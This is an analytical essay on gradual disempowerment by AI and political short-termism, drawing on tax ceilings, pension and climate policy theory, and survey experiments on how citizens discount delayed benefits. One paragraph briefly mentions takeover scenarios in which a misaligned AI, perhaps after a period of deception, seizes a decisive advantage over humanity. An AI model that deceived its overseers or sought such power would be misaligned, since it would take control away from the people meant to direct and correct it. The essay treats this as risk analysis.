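# Political short-termism and slow-onset AI risk: when governments pay now to prevent a gradual loss of human influence

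## Gradual loss of human influence and policies that cost now and pay later

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people may lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step, as AI systems take over the work and decisions that these institutions used to need people for. This could harm humanity without an attack, an accident or an AI revolt. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the hypothesis and made the case for it in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

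Political short-termism, an older subject in political science, is a systematic tendency for policy to favour near-term results despite larger long-term losses. The usual examples are climate change, public debt and pensions. It bears on the gradual loss of human influence because every measure that might slow that loss would have drawbacks soon (slower adoption of AI, a new tax, a less efficient administration), while the benefits would arrive years or decades later and consist mostly of harms avoided. Elected governments have a reputation for refusing such trade-offs.

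### Why economies and states serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues assume that economies, governments and cultures broadly produce what people want, though not that these institutions are just. They give two reasons. People steer institutions on purpose, by voting, striking, boycotting or choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human labour and thought, so whoever controls them has a reason to keep people fed, educated and more or less cooperative. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than voting, and that it is hard to notice because no one has ever lived without it.

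The economy depends on people through wages. For over a century about 60% of US GDP has gone to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so firms mostly employ people to produce what people buy. Culture depends on people to carry it, so a creed that ruined its community tended to vanish with it, which limited how harmful a creed could become. States have needed people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues follow the scholar Charles Tilly, who traced the growth of responsive government to that need, and they see mass schooling and wider voting rights partly as what states had to provide to get a skilled workforce and a motivated army. Dictators also need people to staff the police, who can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising.

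Earlier machines did not break this dependence because they automated narrow tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and left people to move into more complex work. The hypothesis's largest assumption is that AI will be different and substitute for human thinking across nearly all tasks. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, objects that they all take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. If AI does become such a substitute, humans could lose influence without anyone intending it. A firm that insists on human review of every decision loses business to one that does not, and a state that keeps its human analysts worries about a rival that has replaced them.

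Humans could lose influence before AI fully replaces them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, describes a likely earlier stage in which people compete against teams of humans and assistants working together. If those teams win because they are faster or more capable, even though their output expresses values that people working alone would not have expressed, economically and culturally important work would drift away from human values well before any machine worked unaided.

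### From wages to taxes to political voice

Tax is the clearest example of how one loss could lead to the next. The chain begins when firms hand tasks to AI, which lowers the share of national income paid as wages and raises the share that goes to owners of capital. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) write that many, but not all, experts predict this shift, and that demand for some human-made goods and services may survive even if machines become very capable.

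Public revenue comes next, because advanced economies rely mainly on taxing labour. Korinek and Lockwood derive a ceiling on what labour taxes can raise, which Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, reproduce in this form:

$$\max \frac{\text{labour tax revenue}}{\text{GDP}} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how strongly the taxable supply of labour responds to take-home pay. With ε set at 0.5 for illustration, the ceiling on revenue from wage taxes, whatever the tax rate, is 46% of GDP when capital takes 40% of income, 18% when it takes 80%, and about 5% when it takes 95%.

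A government in that position looks for other revenue, mainly by taxing the profits of AI companies. Irwin and colleagues point out that multinational firms already book profits in low-tax countries, so the government may fail to collect part of this tax while unemployment pushes its spending up. If it does collect the tax, it comes to depend on a small number of very productive firms for revenue.

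At that point the government needs its citizens less. It loses less by neglecting schools or public consent than a government whose income depends on a skilled and willing workforce. Kulveit and colleagues compare it with rentier states, which draw their income from oil or similar sources, tax their people little and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. Irwin and colleagues make the same comparison and write that most citizens of states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, so the comparison is a better guide to citizens' political influence than to their living standards.

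Redistribution is the obvious remedy, but it could further weaken people's influence. People who live on government transfers have less influence over the state than people whose taxes fund it, so a generous government would support them financially but gain power over them. Meanwhile, the companies replacing workers would have growing wealth to spend on lobbying.

Tax data do not yet show income shifting from workers to capital. Social security contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26 of 36 countries between 2023 and 2024, and revenue from personal income tax rose in 28, according to the OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly rich countries. Corporate income tax supplied only 11.9% of tax revenue in 2023, and its share fell that year, according to the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025). These figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because governments raised effective tax rates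 on labour in this period, and higher rates can hold up revenue for a while even if the tax base is shrinking. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, Long (2026) rejects the forecast of a shift to capital outright and advises governments not to change the tax base because of it.

The claim that citizens lose political voice when governments stop depending on their taxes is the least supported step in the argument. It rests on history and an analogy with oil states, and an elected government would still need votes even if it no longer needed taxpayers. Kulveit and colleagues respond that elections could continue while the real decisions move to AI systems that neither voters nor politicians can understand.

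### What makes the risk slow

Most work on catastrophic AI risk has dealt with sudden events. In takeover scenarios, a misaligned system, perhaps after a period of deception, acts abruptly to gain a decisive advantage over humanity. In misuse scenarios, someone launches a cyberattack or releases an engineered pathogen. Such events happen at a specific time and usually have a culprit, and developers can test a model for the dangerous ability beforehand.

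Gradual disempowerment is a slow-onset risk because its harm would accumulate over years without one visible disaster. It could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked, and it would not need a particular advance in capability to trigger it. Economic figures might look excellent throughout. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth or grow richer while their influence over economic and political decisions shrinks towards nothing. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to afford necessities because AI-driven activity outbids them for land, energy and raw materials.

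A gradual loss of human influence would become a catastrophe if it were permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between the influence people have at a given moment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the probability that they lose it permanently. A country could score well on present influence and still be heading for a loss it could not realistically reverse. The paper also stresses that dependence on AI need not lead to such a loss.

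Climate policy deals in centuries, but people who worry about a gradual loss of human influence to AI have a shorter timescale in mind, three to five parliamentary terms. In a simulation by Sahoo (2026), in *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance*, the human capacity to govern decays past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years if nobody intervenes. The researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, puts a 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control of the Earth to AI in a way that ends in extinction, with most of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. These figures illustrate the timescale but are not evidence for it, because the simulation's result follows from its assumptions and Critch's figure is a personal estimate.

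### Costs first, benefits later

The political scientist Alan Jacobs supplies the vocabulary for the trade that prevention would involve. A policy investment, as Jacobs (2008), in *The Politics of When*, uses the term, imposes costs in the near term in order to avoid larger losses, or obtain larger gains, in the long term. Public money need not come into it. Boston (2014), in *Governing for the Future*, applies the idea to regulation as well, so a rule that made firms forgo a profitable use of AI could count. An invented example shows the timing:

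| Period | Cost to society | Benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–10 | 1 billion a year | none |
| Years 11–15 | none | none |
| Years 16–35 | none | 2 billion a year |

The country pays 10 billion and gets back 40 billion. If it votes every four years, three elections pass before the first benefit arrives, and the government that introduced the policy may have left office long before then.

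Discounting means giving a benefit or harm less weight the further it lies in the future. At 4% a year, which Korinek and Lockwood cite as a common estimate of the rate at which people discount, the policy in the example is still worthwhile, with benefits worth 15.1 billion today and costs of 8.1 billion. At 8%, the benefits are worth 6.2 billion and the costs 6.7 billion, so the policy is no longer worthwhile. A government that turns down a policy investment is therefore not necessarily short-sighted, since it may have a defensible discount rate or doubt that the benefits will come.

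Boston suggests a modest test, under which short-termism is indefensible when a government fails to prevent a future harm that is clearly foreseeable, serious and cheap enough to avoid. Gradual disempowerment is easily serious enough, but it is harder to call "clearly foreseeable". Short-termism is also not a fixed trait of democracies. Ogami (2024), in *The Conditionality of Political Short‐Termism*, reviewed 57 empirical and experimental studies and found that governments make policy investments under some circumstances and avoid them under others.

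Several measures would count as policy investments against a gradual loss of influence:

- A token tax, which Irwin and colleagues favour, would add a surcharge to the sale of AI output (a token is the small unit of text by which providers bill), raising prices now to build a source of revenue that does not depend on wages.
- A sovereign wealth fund, one of Korinek and Lockwood's preparatory measures, would put public money into AI companies today so that citizens own part of the returns later.
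- Rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, which Kulveit and colleagues discuss, would give up some speed and savings to keep people in control of them.
- Constitutionally protected budgets for prevention, Sahoo's proposal, would keep money out of reach in emergencies so that expertise on long-term problems survives them.

Delay may be unusually harmful here. Jacobs notes that some social problems compound, so early losses enlarge later ones. Kulveit and colleagues describe such a loop, in which firms and individuals who expect automation stop investing in human skills, which makes automation still more attractive. Irwin and colleagues add a political reason to act early. They want the token tax in place before governments lose the incentive to look after their citizens, because after that nobody in power would have a reason to pass it.

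The benefits are still uncertain. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a rule sacrifices, the stronger the temptation to evade it, and countries that adopt such limits may fall behind those that do not. They also concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence.

### Jacobs' three conditions

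Some elected governments do impose costs now for the sake of later gains. Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the Long Term*, looked for the reasons in the history of pension policy in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. Boston restates the result as a set of conditions under which policy investment is most likely:

1. **Electoral safety:** politicians have some protection from voters who would punish them for the costs.
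2. **Expected long-term returns:** political elites broadly agree that the policy will pay off and that the risk of failure is low.
3. **Institutions that keep organised groups from pushing the cost onto others:** investment then becomes the best option these groups have left.

A government can be safe from losing office because the opposition is weak, because voters do not notice a policy's costs, or because a crisis makes those costs easy to justify. A slow-onset risk is unlikely to produce such a crisis.

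It is hard to agree on a policy's returns because long-run effects are complex and later governments can undo the policy. There are also few measures of gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues want statistics on the share of GDP that AI produces and the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, because without them it is difficult to show that human influence is declining or that a policy has slowed the loss.

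Jacobs thinks organised groups such as trade unions and business associations have the staff and the motive to follow distant consequences that most voters ignore, but would rather not pay to address them. They prefer delayed redistribution, which solves a group's future problem by shifting its later costs onto another group, with no payment now. For instance, an industry short of skilled workers can press for immigration rules that let it hire abroad, at the expense of workers at home, instead of paying for training. Paying for a real solution becomes attractive only when the other group can block such a move.

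Electoral safety is therefore necessary but not sufficient in Jacobs' account. It gives politicians room to act but does not determine what they do. When they lack that room and no group can shift its burden to others, he expects no policy change.

Evidence is needed to tell whether conditions drawn from pensions apply in other fields. *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking* reports that across high-income democracies, proportional electoral rules increase electoral safety, and regular bargaining between industry and the state helps governments compensate the groups that lose from a policy. Compensation wins over groups that would otherwise resist, whereas the institutions Jacobs describes leave them no cheaper alternative.

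The claims about AI are strong, but the evidence so far is thinner. Super wicked problem theory, which deals with problems where time is running out and no strong authority is in charge, implies that governments will discount a risk like this one. Sahoo goes further, arguing from theory and simulation that the habit of favouring visible crises over invisible structural risks is the main mechanism of disempowerment. But a government that does little about gradual disempowerment may be discounting it, may not believe in it, or may be giving way to firms that would bear the cost. Do governments give this risk less weight because its harm would come late? If so, would greater electoral safety, firmer agreement on the returns or tighter limits on cost-shifting lead them to pay for prevention?

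## Why super wicked problem theory expects governments to discount the risk

The main theoretical reason to expect governments to discount a risk like this one comes from research on climate policy. *Overcoming the tragedy of super wicked problems* (Levin, Cashore and colleagues, 2012) starts from the fact that greenhouse gas emissions were still accelerating after 20 years of international and domestic effort. In 1973 the planning scholars Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber had used the word "wicked" for problems that nobody can ever declare solved and that offer no chance to learn by trial and error. Levin and colleagues thought this described most policy problems, so they defined a narrower class of "super wicked" problems with four features: time is running out, the people causing the problem are also trying to solve it, the central authority needed to deal with it is weak or missing, and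 policy discounts the future irrationally.

### From three features to a fourth

People who lose a political fight can usually try again, but the first feature can take away that option. Supporters of universal health care in the United States failed in 1993, regrouped, and got a different result under the Obama administration. People who lose a fight over emissions may not get a second chance, because at some point the damage becomes too great to stop or reverse. Compromise does not help much either, since nobody can negotiate with a natural system. *Managing pandemics as super wicked problems* (Auld, Bernstein and colleagues, 2021), a later paper by the same four researchers, adds that scientific evidence sets the deadline, regardless of the electoral calendar.

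The second feature applies because everyone who campaigns for lower emissions also produces some. In the figures that Levin and colleagues cite, homes generated about 17% of US carbon dioxide emissions and passenger vehicles 20%, so no clear line separates culprits from reformers as it might in a dispute over abortion or a military intervention. The third feature applies because no government controls enough of the sources to fix the problem alone. States have to coordinate with one another, and so do industries and levels of government within each state. Current policy is a patchwork of an EU-wide carbon market and separate schemes that US states and Canadian provinces set up.

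Levin and colleagues write that the fourth feature arises "partly as a result" of the other three. They explain the links only loosely, but their two papers contain enough to work them out. The people who decide whether to curb an activity also benefit from it, so they bear the losses from curbing it immediately. There is no authority above governments to hold one of them to its predecessor's promise. Delay also makes the eventual cut steeper and more expensive, so each government that postpones leaves its successor a harder choice.

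As a result, governments typically promise to act later. The Durban climate talks of 2011 ended with a plan to develop a legal framework that might not take effect until 2020, after the date by which scientists thought global emissions had to peak. Some politicians believe that waiting will make action cheaper, for instance because technology will improve. But when the date comes near, the short-term costs look as large as before, and the government is tempted to postpone again.

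The claim that the first three features cause the fourth rests on narrow evidence. Auld and colleagues acknowledge that they derived all four from climate change, where governments were already putting off action, so that case cannot also test the claim. Their second case, COVID-19, has all four features on their reading, but governments responded quite differently. They had hours or days to act, the harm was immediate, and after some early hesitation in Italy and the United States they made strong commitments. Auld and colleagues worry that some of these were too narrow, such as long school closures adopted with little thought for their indirect effects. Governments therefore seem to make weak, postponed commitments when a problem with these features is also slow, as gradual disempowerment would be.

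### Time inconsistency

Levin and colleagues explain the fourth feature by comparing governments with smokers. A smoker knows that she will probably damage her health but smokes anyway for immediate gratification, which is easier because nobody can tell her exactly what will happen to her. She also cares a great deal whether she gets a cigarette now or tomorrow, but hardly at all whether she gets one in a year or a year and a day. So a reformed smoker may pay someone on Monday to hide her cigarettes on Thursday, when she expects her craving to be too strong. Her preferences are time-inconsistent, because on Thursday she will reject a sacrifice she approved on Monday.

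Economists often describe this pattern with the quasi-hyperbolic formula. Seen from year *t*, a stream of costs and benefits is worth

$$V_t = u_t + \beta \sum_{k \geq 1} \delta^{k}\, u_{t+k}$$

where *u* is the cost or benefit in a given year, δ is the yearly discount factor, and β is the present-bias factor, which marks down everything that is not happening now by the same proportion. When β equals 1 there is no present bias and the formula reduces to ordinary discounting at a steady rate.

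Take a policy that costs 10 in year T and returns 25 ten years later, with δ at 0.97 and β at 0.5. A government deciding in year T gets

$$-10 + 0.5 \times 0.97^{10} \times 25 \approx -0.8$$

and rejects the policy. Five years earlier, the same government with the same preferences would have got

$$0.5 \times \left(-10 \times 0.97^{5} + 25 \times 0.97^{15}\right) \approx +3.6$$

and approved it. The judgement flips because, five years ahead, the cost and the benefit both lie in the future, so β shrinks them equally and cannot change which is larger. In year T the cost has become present and escapes the markdown, while the benefit is still subject to it.

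Two governments without present bias make useful comparisons:

| Government | Value judged five years before T | Value judged at T |
|---|---|---|
| Patient (δ = 0.97, β = 1) | +7.2 | +8.4 |
| Present-biased (δ = 0.97, β = 0.5) | +3.6 | −0.8 |
| Steadily impatient (δ = 0.90, β = 1) | −0.8 | −1.3 |

A steadily impatient government never wants the policy and never promises it, while a present-biased government promises it and then backs out. The policy fails in both cases, but a record of broken promises is evidence of present bias rather than steady impatience, and a record of no promises is evidence of the reverse.

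Behaving as if β were low doesn't require a weak will. A minister who will be blamed for a cost this year and will leave office before the benefit arrives has an incentive to behave that way. Levin and colleagues focus mostly on this collective version, in which political institutions favour society's immediate interests and delay changes that would serve its later ones. They want governments to do what the smoker does on Monday and adopt policies that their successors will find hard to reverse.

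### What "irrational" means

Levin and colleagues call discounting irrational when policy does not match what scientists say the problem requires. Almost no country had a climate policy that met this standard in 2012, and "it is this fact we treat as irrational," they write. Although they borrow the example of the smoker, they explicitly depart from the economics of time-inconsistent preferences and do not define irrational discounting by a discount rate. They suggest that debates about the right rate may even contribute to the irrational response.

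The formula describes one cause of inaction, while this definition measures a gap between policy and science, whatever its cause. A government that doubted the science would count as irrational under the definition even if it cared about the year 2100 as much as about this year. So would a government that accepted the science but could not pass a bill because its oil industry opposed it. The theory's fourth feature can therefore be fully present even when nobody gives the future too little weight.

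The definition also needs a target, and climate change has one. Scientists can estimate the effects of each degree of warming, but governments had to agree that 2°C above pre-industrial levels was the limit. In the Cancun Agreements of 2010, they also recognised that the science might call for 1.5°C. From that kind of limit, researchers can work out roughly when emissions must peak, and anyone can then check whether a country's policy is on course.

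### How well gradual disempowerment fits

Gruetzemacher (2018), in *Rethinking AI Strategy and Policy as Entangled Super Wicked Problems*, applied the four features to AI before gradual disempowerment had a name. He divides the subject into several super wicked problems that make one another worse, including military AI, job losses from automation, and the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Of these, job losses come closest to gradual disempowerment. Few others have done this since. Doker (2025), in *The Wicked Nature of AGI*, applies Rittel and Webber's older list of ten wicked features and writes that nobody had yet applied wicked problem theory to AGI, though Gruetzemacher already had. *Position* (2026), which argues that AI should serve the planet as well as people, mentions the four super wicked features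 only to say that they fit many environmental challenges.

Whether time is running out depends on whether the hypothesis of gradual disempowerment is right, and even if it is, AI only partly fits the theory. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible because it may damage the means societies use to correct their mistakes. This is a harsher deadline than the one in climate policy. A climate campaigner who loses a vote in 2030 can still win one in 2040, though perhaps too late to prevent the damage, whereas votes on AI might decide much less by then.

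Nobody can put a date on that deadline for AI, however. On climate change, Auld and colleagues could cite an estimate that warming has a better than even chance of reaching 1.5°C between 2021 and 2040. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised as an open research question. Gruetzemacher cited a survey in which most experts expected AGI within 100 years and an estimate that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation over two decades, but a legislature could not work out from either how long it has.

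Uncertainty of this kind also gives governments a respectable reason to wait. *The Moral Check* (2026) describes the Collingridge dilemma: early in a technology's life it is easy to intervene but hard to foresee the social effects, and by the time the effects are widespread, correcting them is prohibitively expensive. People who favour early action on AI can point to the expense of correcting its effects later, but a law passed before those effects are clear may well regulate the wrong thing.

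The second feature fits well, because people would bring about the loss of human influence through ordinary choices, such as an official using AI to clear a backlog or a lonely person preferring a chatbot's company. Governments would have to limit these uses, but they also want the growth and military strength that AI could bring. Gruetzemacher concludes that regulating automation would only hurt the economy of the country that tried it, and that managing its effects is the realistic aim. Like climate change, AI does have some clear antagonists in the companies that profit from it and have reason to resist rules.

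The lack of a central authority applies only partly to AI. It applies internationally, since states compete over AI and one that limits it alone may fall behind. Gruetzemacher adds that every party gains from cooperation on climate change, but not every party gains from cooperation on AI. At home, though, governments have the authority they need. A state can tax AI output or insist on human judges within its own borders, and much of the benefit would go to its own citizens. A country that cuts emissions alone gets very little benefit, because emissions have the same global effect wherever they occur. Auld and colleagues note that control of borders gave governments more room to act alone against COVID-19 than against climate change, and AI policy seems closer to the pandemic in this respect.

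Central authority may also matter less than the theory implies. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) recommends polycentric governance for AI, the political economist Elinor Ostrom's approach in which many overlapping bodies manage a shared problem. Levin and colleagues also proceed without relying on a world authority, posing three diagnostic questions about how to make a policy last, gather support and spread to more people.

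The fourth feature, as Levin and colleagues define it, fits AI poorly because AI has no equivalent of the 2°C limit. Kulveit and colleagues say there is no compelling positive vision of how very capable AI could coexist with meaningful human influence. Gruetzemacher thinks choosing a desirable outcome is arguably a super wicked problem in itself, since nobody can name a single best future for all of humanity. Doker adds that people do not even agree on what counts as AGI, and that the solution depends on whether they describe it as an engineering problem, which calls for better computing, or an ethical one, which calls for making its behaviour match human values.

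The most prominent public demand concerns superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) rather than a gradual loss of human influence. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) reports that over 133,000 people, including leading AI researchers, have signed a statement from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, calling for international action to prevent the uncontrolled development of superintelligence. A government could fully meet that demand and still let less powerful systems displace people from its economy and administration.

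Levin and colleagues also reserve their criticism for governments that fail to act "in the face of overwhelming evidence". The evidence for gradual disempowerment is far from overwhelming, and the tax data do not yet show the first step in the chain. It might still be possible to apply a weaker standard and hold governments to their own words. If ministers accepted that human influence was at risk and named a measure that would protect it, but did not adopt that measure, this would be the kind of gap between diagnosis and policy that the theory describes.

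### Criticism of the concept

Critics have mostly targeted the older idea of a wicked problem, which the theory of super wicked problems builds on. Turnbull and Hoppe (2019), in *Problematizing 'wickedness'*, reject the older idea on philosophical and practical grounds and argue that policy scholars had better ways to describe public problems before Rittel and Webber. Peters and Tarpey (2019) surveyed policy experts, who thought few problems, if any, had all the attributes of wickedness. Peters and Tarpey still think individual attributes can help in understanding a problem and designing a response.

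The four features seem more informative here when taken one at a time. Calling gradual disempowerment super wicked adds little, since the label was made to fit climate change. The second feature explains why support for limits on AI could be weak even among people who fear the outcome. The third explains why a willing government might hold back, although neither feature shows that the government discounts the future.

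### Length as the whole explanation

Thomas Hale, a professor at Oxford, offers a simpler account in *Long Problems* (2024). He accepts that length is not the only way to understand climate change but thinks that concentrating on it can reshape how people see the politics. A long problem, in his definition, spans more than one human lifetime. The review of the book in the Stanford Social Innovation Review sets out three difficulties:

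- People must act long before they see results, when the costs are certain and the benefits are not, so whoever would bear most of the costs obstructs action. Hale calls this the early action paradox.
- Those who would benefit are not present to argue for themselves. These are shadow interests.
- A policy may stay in force after the problem has changed and it has stopped being useful, which he calls institutional lag.

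An advantage of Hale's account over the super wicked one is that it doesn't assume anyone is irrational. Voters can reasonably doubt a distant benefit, and companies that fight a cost they are sure to bear are protecting their interests. Hale also sees a trap like the one in gradual disempowerment. As a long problem becomes urgent, people turn to immediate survival, and support for long-term governance falls just when it would be most useful.

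By his definition, however, gradual disempowerment is hardly a long problem. If it arrives within 15 or 20 years, as the more worried researchers expect, most of today's voters will live to see it and can speak for themselves, so shadow interests would matter much less than they do with climate change. The early action paradox would still apply in full, and institutional lag might be worse, because a rule written for this year's AI systems could be irrelevant within a few years.

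The two theories predict different things. If a long timescale is the main obstacle, governments should find it easier to act on gradual AI risk than on climate change, whose harms stretch over centuries. If the first three super wicked features are the obstacle, a shorter timescale should help only a little. The comparison is imperfect because the evidence of harm is much stronger for climate change, and that alone might lead a government to act faster on it.

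Hale advises treating climate change as a transition and paying attention to rates of change instead of final outcomes. The same approach might partly get round the lack of a target for AI. Citizens could notice that AI systems made twice as many official decisions this year as last, and decide that this is too fast, without agreeing on the ideal division of work between people and machines in 2060.

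### Other reasons a government might do nothing

If a government takes no action on gradual disempowerment for ten years, present bias is one possible explanation, but at least four others would produce the same inaction. Present bias would be recognisable if the government approved a measure that started some years later, then dropped it as the date approached, although nothing else had changed. If the government has never approved such a measure, there is no way to check for this pattern. Finding out whether any government has would require checking the record of AI law.

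The first is disbelief. The government may think the harm is unlikely, understandably, since Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that people may be unable to recognise some of these harms in advance. If evidence persuades officials and policy soon follows, doubt was the obstacle, whereas a government that accepts the assessment and still delays looks more like a discounter. Another test is to change the date of the harm. Someone who discounts will care less about a harm in 25 years than about an equally likely one in five, while the date will make no difference to someone who does not believe in the harm. In practice, more distant harms are usually less certain too, so researchers need something like a survey experiment that changes the delay while keeping the probability the same.

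Inattention differs from discounting because the government has not formed a view. A government that discounts has considered a policy and put it off, so its impact assessments, committee minutes or consultation papers should contain some trace of that decision. If they don't, inattention is the better guess. A parliamentary inquiry or press coverage can then test that guess, because it draws attention to the problem without changing what prevention costs or when the benefits arrive. If policy starts to change, inattention was the obstacle. Auld and colleagues note that a pandemic's immediate effects draw attention that climate change often lacks, and a harm masked by good economic figures would probably get even less attention than climate change.

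Conflict over who pays is harder to distinguish from discounting, because early costs also have to fall on somebody. One test is whether support changes when the payer changes but the dates stay the same. If a policy passes once the firms or workers who would lose are compensated, even though its benefits are as distant as before, then the dispute was about distribution. Who opposes the policy is another clue. Discounting would produce reluctance across the public, including among people who would gain later, while a conflict over costs would produce resistance mainly from those who expect to pay. Levin and colleagues tend to see climate politics as "battles we are waging against ourselves", which makes it easy to miss conflict over who pays. Oil companies' spending to confuse the climate debate, which the review of Hale's book mentions, looks much more like a fight between separate parties.

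Fear of losing a race may be the explanation most specific to AI. A government might care a great deal about the future but hold back from limiting AI because it expects a rival that keeps automating to dominate it later. It should be willing to accept limits once its rivals accept them too and it can check that they comply, whereas a government that discounts the future would still refuse, because even under a treaty the costs would come before the benefits. A racing government also pays now for research, chips and power stations that will take years to pay off, which is a policy investment in Jacobs' sense. If it does this readily while refusing to pay for human oversight, its problem is not a general neglect of the future. Gruetzemacher lists military AI as a case of hyperbolic discounting, but his entry describes policymakers who pursue long-term strategic benefits as well as short-term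 ones, which sounds more like rivalry than impatience.

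## How far citizens discount benefits that arrive late

Political scientists have often assumed that voters care much more about a policy's immediate effects than its later ones, which would explain why politicians avoid paying now to prevent a distant harm. In 2008, the political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews found that public opinion research had barely examined this assumption. They tested it with a survey experiment in which randomly assigned groups read different versions of the same proposal, so that they could attribute a difference in support to the detail that changed.

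### An American pension reform with three dates

*Does Timing Matter?* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2008), a conference draft, reports a February 2008 survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,067 American adults. Participants read that Social Security, the US public pension system funded by a payroll tax on workers, was heading for financial trouble. A reform would immediately raise the average worker's tax by $300 a year and cut the typical pension by the same amount. The savings would prevent much larger tax rises and pension cuts later. Some participants read that the trouble was 5 years away, others 10 or 40 years.

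Jacobs and Matthews combined three questions about the reform into a support scale from 0 to 1. The support figures below come from the 374 participants whose version described the same later benefit at every date. The last column gives the full sample's median answer to an open-ended question about when the trouble would start.

| Date in the proposal | Support (0 to 1) | When participants expected trouble |
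|---|---|---|
| 5 years away | 0.45 | 6 years |
| 10 years away | 0.40 | 10 years |
| 40 years away | 0.35 | 20 years |

Support fell by about 0.10 between 5 and 40 years, roughly the gap between people with and without a college degree. Half of the fall came between 5 and 10 years, and the decline after 10 years was small enough to be chance. Participants didn't fully believe the 40-year date, so the experiment probably understates the effect of a 40-year wait. Across all versions of the reform, between 56% and 59% of participants opposed it on each of the three questions.

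The result is harder to interpret because the tax rise would last until the trouble began. A worker would pay $1,500 in total if the trouble was 5 years away and $12,000 if it was 40 years away, so even someone who gave the future its full weight could prefer the 5-year version as the better deal. Jacobs and Matthews put the yearly return at about 15% in the 5-year version and 2% in the 40-year one. They therefore gave some participants versions in which the later benefit grew with the delay, to keep the return steady at 2.9%. They did not detect a smaller effect of timing in those versions, but their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference.

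The published article, *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (Jacobs and Matthews 2012), also finds significant discounting. It adds a second wave of interviews from July and August 2008, so the 1,067 people in the draft are only part of its sample. A summary for general readers, *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (Jacobs and Matthews 2013), reports that support was nearly 20% higher when the crisis was 5 years away than when it was 40 years away. The draft's figures give a difference of 29%. If both percentages are relative, adding the second wave shrank the effect, and the draft's 0.10 is best read as the upper end of a moderate effect.

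### Impatience, low salience and uncertainty

The draft separates three reasons why a late benefit might win less support. The first is impatience, meaning that people value welfare less simply because it comes later. The second is low salience, or lack of attention. People have little time for politics, and a distant problem is less vivid than a current one and less likely to produce a focusing event, which is a disaster or crisis that suddenly draws public attention. The third is uncertainty, meaning that people doubt the benefit will come at all.

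Citizens tend to doubt a benefit more the later it is due, for two reasons. First, a longer chain of cause and effect can fail at more points, and an economic forecast for 2050 is less reliable than one for next year. Second, governments can change their minds. When a fund builds up over decades, each new set of politicians is tempted to spend it on something else, and voters who pay in today cannot stop them.

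Inattention was the easiest cause of discounting to control for. Every version of the survey stated the benefits several times, and a summary stayed on screen while participants answered. Delay still lowered support, so inattention cannot be the only cause. It could matter much more outside a survey, where voters have no such summary in front of them.

Impatience and uncertainty are much harder to tell apart, because they can produce identical choices. Suppose a person gives a benefit that is *t* years away the weight

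$$w(t) = \delta^{t}\,(1-h)^{t}$$

where δ is the yearly discount factor and *h* is the chance, each year, that the policy fails or a government abandons it. A perfectly patient person (δ = 1) who expects a 5% yearly risk of failure gives a benefit 0.77 of its full weight after 5 years, 0.60 after 10 and 0.13 after 40. An impatient person with δ = 0.95 who trusts the government completely arrives at exactly the same weights. Nobody could tell from their answers which was which.

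Jacobs and Matthews therefore varied how certain the reform sounded. Some participants read that experts agreed it would work and that carrying it out was simple bookkeeping. In the draft, this reassurance shifted belief that the reform would work by only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it had no detectable effect on discounting. The 2013 summary, which reflects the fuller study, reports that the same reassurance significantly reduced the timing effect. This suggests a real but modest effect that the first wave was too small to detect.

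The published article found little evidence that people discount later benefits out of impatience, or that they prefer to pay later because they expect to be better off by then. It concludes that they discount these benefits largely because they are uncertain whether policies work over the long run and whether politicians keep their commitments. If that is right, the discounting in this experiment has little to do with the present bias that leads smokers to break their promises to quit. Many participants may have cared about the later benefit but doubted that it would arrive.

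### Finland, Japan and the United Kingdom

Researchers have since repeated the test elsewhere, mostly by asking people to choose between pairs of invented policies whose features vary at random. From many choices, they can estimate how much each feature affects a policy's chance of being picked. *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan* (Barnfield, 2024) builds on two of these experiments, one by Christensen and Rapeli in Finland and one by Sparkman and colleagues in Japan.

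In the Finnish experiment, from February 2019, 830 participants each chose between policies seven times. The policies differed in when their benefits would arrive and in six other features, including the cost, the size of the benefit and the chance of success. Policies with benefits in 5 to 10 years were as popular as those with benefits within two years. A delay of 20 to 30 years made a policy 3.7 percentage points less likely to be chosen, while a large tax increase made it 19 points less likely. In Japan, by contrast, support fell in a roughly straight line as the delay grew, up to the longest delay of 50 years.

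Barnfield tested whether people discount late benefits because they expect to be dead by then. In April 2023 he recruited 2,405 people in the United Kingdom, in three age groups of about 800. Each person made eight choices between policies that would save between 500 and 100,000 lives and cost between £10 million and £500 million. Half the participants saw the delay in years, and the other half were told whether the benefits would come within their lifetime, shortly after it or long after it.

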